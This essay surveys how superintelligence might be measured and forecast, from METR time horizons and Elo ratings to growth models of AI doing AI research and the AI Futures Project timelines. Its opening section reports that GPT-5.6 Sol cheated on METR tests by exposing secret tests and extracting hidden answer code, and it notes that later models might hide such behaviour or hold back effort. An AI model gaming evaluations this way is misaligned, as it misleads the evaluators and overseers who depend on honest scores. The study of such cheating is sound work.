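The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons.

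| Treatment of attempts in which Sol cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for its program. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested using the same basic software.

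METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats stealing an answer as equal to working it out. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval's upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

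METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on OpenAI's other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but a forecaster who uses the trend to decide which measurement to believe can't then use that measurement as independent evidence for the trend.

Cheating could become a bigger problem with more capable systems, because METR's staff have to recognise it. Sol cheated fairly openly, but METR warns that if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may just have learned to avoid detection. A superintelligent system's test score would be hard to interpret even if the tasks were long enough, because nobody could be sure that it had solved them as intended or tried its best.

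In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit was therefore a limit of one set of tasks, not of the method. But at that rate, the horizon would grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) after 5.6 more doublings, or about 20 months. METR would then need tasks that take a person more than a year. Timing people on those tasks would take just as long, so METR would have to rely on estimates of human time, which are themselves forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone adding longer tasks also publish plots that show whether human time still tracks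 difficulty for AI.

### Which height on the graph means superintelligence

Even with a test that never saturated, forecasters would need to know which score counts as superintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, think nobody knows this. On the book's website, in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that people can often extend a steady line by a year or two. But they argue that people can't tell from the line's height what a system will be able to do, which is what they want to know.

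Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, which restates a language model's loss as the number of equally likely next words it is in effect choosing between. A forecaster may correctly predict that perplexity will fall to a certain value, but nobody can tell how well a model with that perplexity will play chess until someone builds and tests it. They argue that the same is true of the level at which AI becomes able to kill everyone.

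Some abilities can be predicted by extrapolation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models, and someone could do the same for chess by fitting a curve to the perplexity and chess ratings of many models. This works when existing models already have some of the ability and training methods stay much the same. If either condition fails, the curve can mislead. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, so a forecast based on loss would have been misleading.

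Neither condition is likely to hold for superintelligence. No existing system is close enough to provide data points, and nobody has a scale for many of the abilities that matter, such as running a country's economic policy. Forecasters also have to think of an ability before they can plot its trend. In December 2026, US government agencies and several large technology companies called for a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. While the details were still unclear, Zvi wrote in *AI #197*, part of his weekly AI newsletter, that AI will gain capabilities in ways people weren't considering in advance, only some of which would seem obvious in hindsight.

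### Ratings from contests between machines

Chess and Go programs passed the best human players years ago, but people can still measure their progress by having them play each other. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). The formula has no maximum rating, and the rules of the game decide who wins.

In 2017, DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before at 3,739, and its successor AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. A gap of 1,446 points means the older program should win about one game in 4,000. DeepMind couldn't have measured this gap from their match alone, which AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, because any sufficiently large gap could produce that score. It also needed results from programs of intermediate strength. A superintelligence that appeared suddenly, far ahead of every rival, might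 beat all of them every time, and the results would then put only a lower limit on its rating.

A high rating against other machines can also hide weaknesses. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program whose usual results put it far above any human professional. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo. A single rating implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. KataGo's losses show that this can fail badly.

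Games have ceilings too. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts (checkers) leads to a draw, so no future intelligence can play it better than a program that already plays perfectly. This wouldn't be a serious limit if there were contests for enough other skills. For example, one AI system could defend a computer network while another attacked it. Success would be easy to observe, and there would be no maximum score like the one GPT-6 Astra reached on ExploitBench.

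Most work has no such rules. Companies rate chatbots with Elo-style systems by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Such a rating can rise without limit, but it measures which answers people prefer. When voters can't understand either answer, the better-written one may win even if it is wrong. A contest is therefore a good measure of superhuman ability only if something other than human opinion decides the winner.

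### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

People can check some answers they could never have found. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check an answer by multiplying the factors. A tester doesn't need to know the factors in advance, and can make the problem harder by choosing a longer number.

Formal proofs extend this to much of mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes each step of a proof in a form that a small program can check. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would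 take about 24 years to read the original. Because a program checks the proof, people only have to make sure that the program is sound and that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

Solving a mathematical problem that has been open for more than 160 years would be excellent evidence that a system can do something no mathematician had managed. It wouldn't show how much better than a mathematician the system is, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. Some famous problems may only need a trick that everyone has missed. Once someone publishes the solution, the problem is also of little use for testing later systems.

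Optimisation problems give a more continuous measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to compare AI with people. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run, and the best improved the time by about 1.5%.

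METR turns these results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI would achieve the same improvement. The highest estimate was $3,300. This measure still requires a human baseline, and if AI achieves more than people at every budget, the horizon will be undefined. Training time will still be measurable, and better systems will be able to reduce it until the hardware can't do the job any faster.

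### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence in 2007 that doesn't refer to people at all. They start from the idea that an intelligent agent does well in many different environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a maze or a stock market. The agent π has the intelligence

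Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The formula gives simple environments more weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program.

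Nobody can calculate this number exactly, even with unlimited computing power, because no program can work out K, the length of the shortest program that simulates an environment, for every environment. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all environments in order until it finds one with a K above a million bits, and then simulates it. This program might be only ten thousand bits long, so the environment's K would be at most ten thousand bits, which is a contradiction. People can put an upper limit on K by finding a program that simulates the environment, but they generally can't prove that no shorter one exists.

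The formula also depends on the programming language, since a program short in one language may be long in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent optimal under one language can score close to the minimum under another.

In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness approximated Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by testing simple learning programs in environments randomly generated from short programs. The scores ranked the learners roughly as expected. But even the exact measure is a poor guide to what people want to know about superintelligence, because it gives much more weight to simple environments than to complex ones. A scientific problem that takes a 1,000-bit program to simulate has a weight of 2^−1000, so an agent that solves it scores almost no higher than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter showed that intelligence above human level can be defined without circularity,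 which answers critics who think the idea makes no sense, but they did not provide a practical way to measure it.

### What people could still measure

Ordinary tests would still help date when AI passes the best people at a particular skill, because a score near the maximum would be enough evidence. Above that level, people could measure performance on tasks whose results can be checked mechanically or against what happens in the world. They could time how long a system takes to design a working chip, count the proofs that Lean accepts, or compare its forecasts with later events. These measurements could show that a system was far beyond human ability in mathematics, engineering and several other fields.

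Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed people in virtually all domains, including ones where the result is hard to judge. If a government followed a machine's advice on foreign policy and avoided a war, historians might argue for decades about whether the advice was the reason. Testers could collect many such cases, but each would take years, and nobody would see what would have happened without the advice.

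People also can't safely assume that a system with superhuman scores on checkable tasks is equally good at everything else. An AI company could prove that its system was better at mathematics than anyone alive and still have no good way to tell whether it was better at diplomacy. Newsroom America notes that AI companies can train models most effectively on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, so the skills that are easiest to measure above human level are likely to improve fastest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a large gap between benchmarks and real research work.

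## How AI research done by AI changes the curve

Coding and mathematics, the skills that AI companies can train most effectively, make up much of an AI researcher's work. As AI takes over more of that work, progress in AI depends more on AI itself, and a curve fitted to the years when people did the research may stop applying. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds still better AI. Chip-making already has a similar loop, in which faster chips run the software engineers use to design the next chips, but it hasn't led to explosive growth. Whether AI will be different depends on how strong its loop is.

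### Why it matters who does the research

Economists usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up research by only 52%. The exponent β is above zero when ideas get harder to find.

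With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises. Progress has probably kept up so far because companies kept expanding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year, staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew by a factor of 3.3. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that research effort will keep growing at that pace.

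Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals C × A, where C is computing power. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent on A is 0.5 while a fixed human staff does the research and 1.1 once AI does it. Progress that would have slowed down therefore speeds up, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. The equation models only growth in the number of researchers. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

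### Three curves that start out alike

The equation is simpler with the constants collected into k and with e in place of λ − β:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

A now stands for capability in general, and e measures how much easier or harder each gain makes the next percentage gain. Growth is slower than exponential if e is below zero, exponential if e is zero, and hyperbolic if e is above zero. If A starts at 1 and e isn't zero, the solution is A = (1 − ekt)^(−1/e). If e is positive, A reaches infinity after 1/(ek) years. With k = 0.7 a year, A grows as follows.

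| Years | e = −0.1 | e = 0 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 | 74 |
| 10 | 202 | 1,097 | 169,000 |
| 14 | 926 | 18,000 | About 10^17 |

The exponential never reaches infinity, while the curve with e = 0.1 does so after 14.3 years. After one year, however, they differ by only 3%. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to more than twice it, which is too wide to detect a 3% gap. Even an exact measurement of 2.07 would also fit an exponential with k = 0.726. Estimates of doubling time are also too uncertain to tell the curves apart. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, but METR's estimated doubling time changed by a third depending on whether the fit began in 2023 or 2024.

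Better measurements wouldn't fully solve this. Ord shows that without knowing the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a limited stretch of data, because faster growth later can make up for slow growth earlier. If capability rose by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months, a forecaster using the equation above would expect it to reach infinity. But if that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which keeps speeding up but never reaches infinity.

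The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure A. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024, so e = −1 if A is the index itself and e = 0 if A is the exponential of the index. Switching between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't affect whether it reaches infinity, but on some scales an infinite value wouldn't imply unlimited capability. For example, an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of tasks METR uses.

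Hardly anyone expects capability to become infinite, since some practical or physical limit would stop it first. If a model predicts infinite capability on a certain date, some factor it leaves out must slow growth by then.

### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* predicting that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle. The three engineers thought a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate against nature.

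They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the growth equation to them. The exponent e came out at about 1, so that doubling the population also doubled its growth rate. Their formula was

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is remarkably good for two thousand years of history. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming a Friday the 13th was a joke, but they defended the fit seriously. Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, they calculated, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

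| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula fitted because of a real feedback loop. More people had more ideas, some of those ideas improved farming, and the extra food supported more people. Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that for most of history such advances led to larger populations and hardly raised living standards. In the last century or so, people became richer and had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

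*End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, instead faults the formula for ignoring finite resources. No population with finite resources could have followed the formula to the end. But growth slowed while most of the world was getting richer, so smaller families explain the failure better than scarcity does.

People who watched only total population were very late to see that the trend had broken. In 1987, nineteen years after growth had peaked, Umpleby published the follow-up "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Earlier growth had given it a lead, which hid the slowdown. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, above the 1968 peak, so anyone who compared growth rates could already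 have seen that it was failing.

The good fit was probably also partly luck. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the claim with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that population entered its hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Extrapolating from that phase gives a date of 2030, close to the original one. But in the physics blog's app, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well, so the choice of exponent can move the date by decades.

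A forecast of an intelligence explosion relies on a similar loop, and the population case suggests checking each link in that loop as well as the fit of the curve. The AI loop is more reliable in one respect, because a company can turn income into more AI researchers by buying chips, while population growth depends on people deciding to have children.

### Roodman's model of economic growth

Roodman studied total world economic output rather than population, because output better reflects the capacity to innovate. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019. The simple curve through these points reaches infinity around 2047. Its e in the growth equation is about 0.56.

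He also built a version with random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward, and used it to simulate 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that no explosion would ever happen was 1 in 10^69. That last number can't be taken at face value, because it leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

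Roodman explains the acceleration with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, the economy adds four units to each, which raises them from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology stays constant, or improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy produces, the runaway growth disappears.

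Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to one point and predicting the next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of his simulations each time, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model allows for. The four points since 1990 were all low. He concludes that growth of this kind is unstable, and that another economic explosion, if there is one, would most plausibly come through AI. He doesn't forecast infinite output in 2047. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the simulated explosion ended in a collapse.

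The model shares von Foerster's main weakness: it assumes that extra output produces extra people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the shift to smaller families together explain both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150 years. On this account, growth became steady because people had fewer children as they got richer. If AI can replace human workers, more output could again produce more labour, and growth might accelerate again. That depends on what AI can do, which nobody can learn from the history of world output.

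### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) models AI development to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. It measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used in training with the quality of the algorithms.

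1. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute is necessary to train the 100% system than the 20% system. His range runs from ten times to a billion times as much, with the most weight around 10,000 times.
2. He models how quickly companies increase effective compute by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms.
3. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Impressive systems also attract more investment.
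4. The time that effective compute takes to cross the gap is the length of the takeoff.

He estimated that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years, and reaching significantly superhuman AI less than another year. Capability rises continuously in the model, but fast enough that the world would have little time to react.

The width of the gap matters a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in training compute and about three times a year in algorithmic efficiency, for a combined 12 to 15 times a year. At that rate, without any help from AI, companies would cross a tenfold gap in less than a year, a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years, and a billionfold gap in about eight. Davidson had to estimate the gap from loose comparisons, such as the difference in brain size between people of different ability. He also guessed that heavy investment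 in AI would start around 2034, which was much too late.

AI can speed up AI research greatly around the time it matches human researchers, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes 20,000 people two years today, and that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or four million researcher-years, by the time AI matches human researchers. A company that has just trained such an AI with 10^32 operations over four months could use a tenth of the same computers to run about 100 million copies, if each needs 10^16 operations a second. The copies would do four million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. This assumes that they don't get in each other's way and need only time to think.

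### Returns to software research, and what could hold it back

In Jones's model, λ/β is the return to research. When growth is steady, this return equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If it is above 1, λ is larger than β, so e is positive once AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses similar ratios, following earlier work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson.

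Forecasters don't know whether the return is above or below 1, the threshold for an explosion in the equation. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about as fast as research inputs have grown, which gives a return of 1. Other estimates they cite range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in inputs, the return could be from about 0.4 to 2.1.

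Computing power for experiments may be the tightest limit on AI research done by AI. Researchers test most new ideas by training models, and in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went on final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments and other training. If 100 million AIs doing research had to share the same chips, most would be waiting for results. They might compensate by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used past changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to estimate how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

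Work that still needs people also limits how much AI can speed up research. If people do a tenth of the work, and each project has to wait for their part, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is. More researchers can't always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

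Ord adds another limit, the time each round of improvement takes, which more computing power may not remove. He starts from an example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in which AI researchers run on chips that they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. But if no round can take less than a month, the pace settles at one doubling a month. Speed then grows by a factor of about 4,000 a year, which is fast but still exponential, so it never reaches infinity.

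He proves more generally that when improvement comes in rounds, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit before that date. Some rounds are already short, since an AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But training a new model from scratch takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Limits on working in parallel could also delay a singularity even after machines do all the research, according to the title of a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).

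Ord thinks the most likely path has several phases. Growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each round of research, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally levels off. Extrapolating from the first phase would therefore underestimate later progress, while extrapolating from the second would overestimate it. He warns that growth that stays finite isn't necessarily safe, since even a tenfold speedup in research would bring a decade of progress every year.

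### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and eight other economists avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their formal work because some people use it for any help AI gives to AI research and others only for full automation. They ask whether AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Full automation isn't enough for this if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

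Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They assume the first is 1. For the third, they measure capability as the exponential of Epoch AI's index and get 6.5, which means a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 index points. They also assume better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent increase in compute. The loop then sustains itself if each additional index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

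The best available estimate is that each point makes engineers about 9% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Each point gained would then lead to roughly another 0.6 points through better research, those to another 0.35, and so on. The loop would more than double the effect of an initial improvement, but the extra gains would shrink toward zero.

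This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold and research inputs grow as before, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain is about 4% a point, too low for either threshold. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

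The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the figure for the newest models may be higher. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers, the April 2026 version did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. These are the companies' own figures. OpenAI's suggests that it finds AI very useful in research, but also that research inputs are growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would make the return lower.

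Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the other process. Some parts of training also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check whether a change worked, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs.

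Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in computing. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved faster at the scale of the largest models than at small scale. Some improvements may therefore be of little use until a company has more chips. If so, millions of AIs doing research on a fixed stock of hardware could run out of useful discoveries to make. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers, and might have found different algorithms otherwise. We can't tell from the past trend which explanation is right.

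More chips would ease several of these limits, and AI companies can buy them with the revenue that better AI brings in. This creates a second, slower feedback loop that depends on investors, factories and electricity. Local opposition can also slow it, and helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The loop may also improve some skills much more than others. AI that is excellent at optimising code could speed up the search for better algorithms without becoming much better at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration would bring superhuman performance in mathematics and software much sooner, but might not lead to superintelligence.

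METR estimates that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed within a year, but this doesn't show whether the loop will last, since one that later dies away could produce the same doubling. Evidence from inside the companies would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Ord wants companies to report how long each round of training takes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one of the most important numbers, the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

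## One forecast in detail: the AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to calculate how long AI would take to go from helping with research to doing all of it, and then to superintelligence. The group publishes its model, guesses and changes of mind, so readers can see which inputs affect the forecast date. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

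The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, though many readers took it to be the date the authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time the story came out, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. A mode comes earlier than a median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates, as it does in nearly all AI forecasts. The post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five possible futures would go more slowly.

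### The curve behind the 2025 forecast

The model behind *AI 2027* started from METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. The main complaint was that *AI 2027* assumed the shape of this curve rather than deriving it from METR's data.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast date hardly depends on today's horizon, which is the one thing METR has actually measured. When the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, and infinitely many take 10D. With a D of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its length today. Going from 15 minutes to a working month takes about 28 months. If the true starting point were a thousand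 times shorter, it would take 39 months. The same error would therefore add 11 months on this curve, compared with 45 on an exponential with a constant 4.5-month doubling time.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) repeats his argument that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. That is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the curve is bending now or that 10% is the right amount. When METR compared curves in early 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic one. Growth has sped up since, but a single change of pace around 2024 would explain that just as well as a curve that keeps steepening would.

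By August 2026 the authors had moved closer to titotal's view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they wanted other methods because people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will steepen, and the answer can change the forecast vastly. They also doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

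In December 2025 the group replaced the old model with one that divides the path into three stages.

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon that the forecaster thinks such a system needs. It lets the trend slow down if computing power grows more slowly, and speed up as AI helps with the research.
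2. AI automates research taste, the group's name for skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself with no need for human researchers. The model follows its progress past "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to superintelligence.

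The group defines superintelligence as AI for which the gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. This is more precise than "greatly exceeds", but it still requires a scale for each task for measuring both gaps.

Stages one and two end sooner if AI helps more with the work, but the third can either speed up or slow down. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same experiments, but each discovery is harder to make than the last. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, each doubling of capability comes sooner than the one before, which is what a positive e means in the growth equation. Otherwise the explosion fizzles out until the company gets more computing power. The AI Futures Project reports simulated runs of both kinds, and some go from SAR to superintelligence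 in months.

Only some of the inputs come from data. The authors call the rest intuitive guesses.

| Input | Source | Values used in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing models | METR's tests | Measured |
| Present doubling time of the horizon | Judgment from METR's data | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 (Lifland) |
| 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs | Judgment | 1 year (Kokotajlo) |
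| Whether doublings speed up by themselves | Judgment | Users can choose |
| How much more the best researcher's taste achieves than a median one's | Judgment, partly from an outside test | 4 (Kokotajlo, Lifland), 4.35 (Halstead) |
| How fast AI's taste improves, on the model's own scale | Judgment, partly from the same test | 2.3 (Lifland), 2.69 (Halstead), 3 (Kokotajlo) |

The table runs roughly in the order of the stages, and the measurements are all near the top, so they support a forecast of automated coding better than one of superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he didn't trust the model very much on when the takeoff would start, and trusted it even less on how fast the takeoff would be.

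The authors then adjust the results by hand. Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for a possible shortage of training data. The model also gave a 43% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised that to 60% because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

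### The forecast moves later, then earlier

In its December model, the group moved its dates for full automation of coding three to five years later, more because of changes to the modelling than because of new evidence. The main change was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, a speedup that nobody had observed.

*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* presented 2034 as a delay to a "doom timeline". Comparing 2034 with the 2027 date in the story *AI 2027* exaggerates the change, because the authors' medians were already 2028 or later when it came out. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than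 in *AI 2027* and gave "around 2030" as his new date.

He had doubts about the revision. He felt intuitively that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, but decided he was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. Less than four months later, he had moved most of the way back to his earlier forecast.

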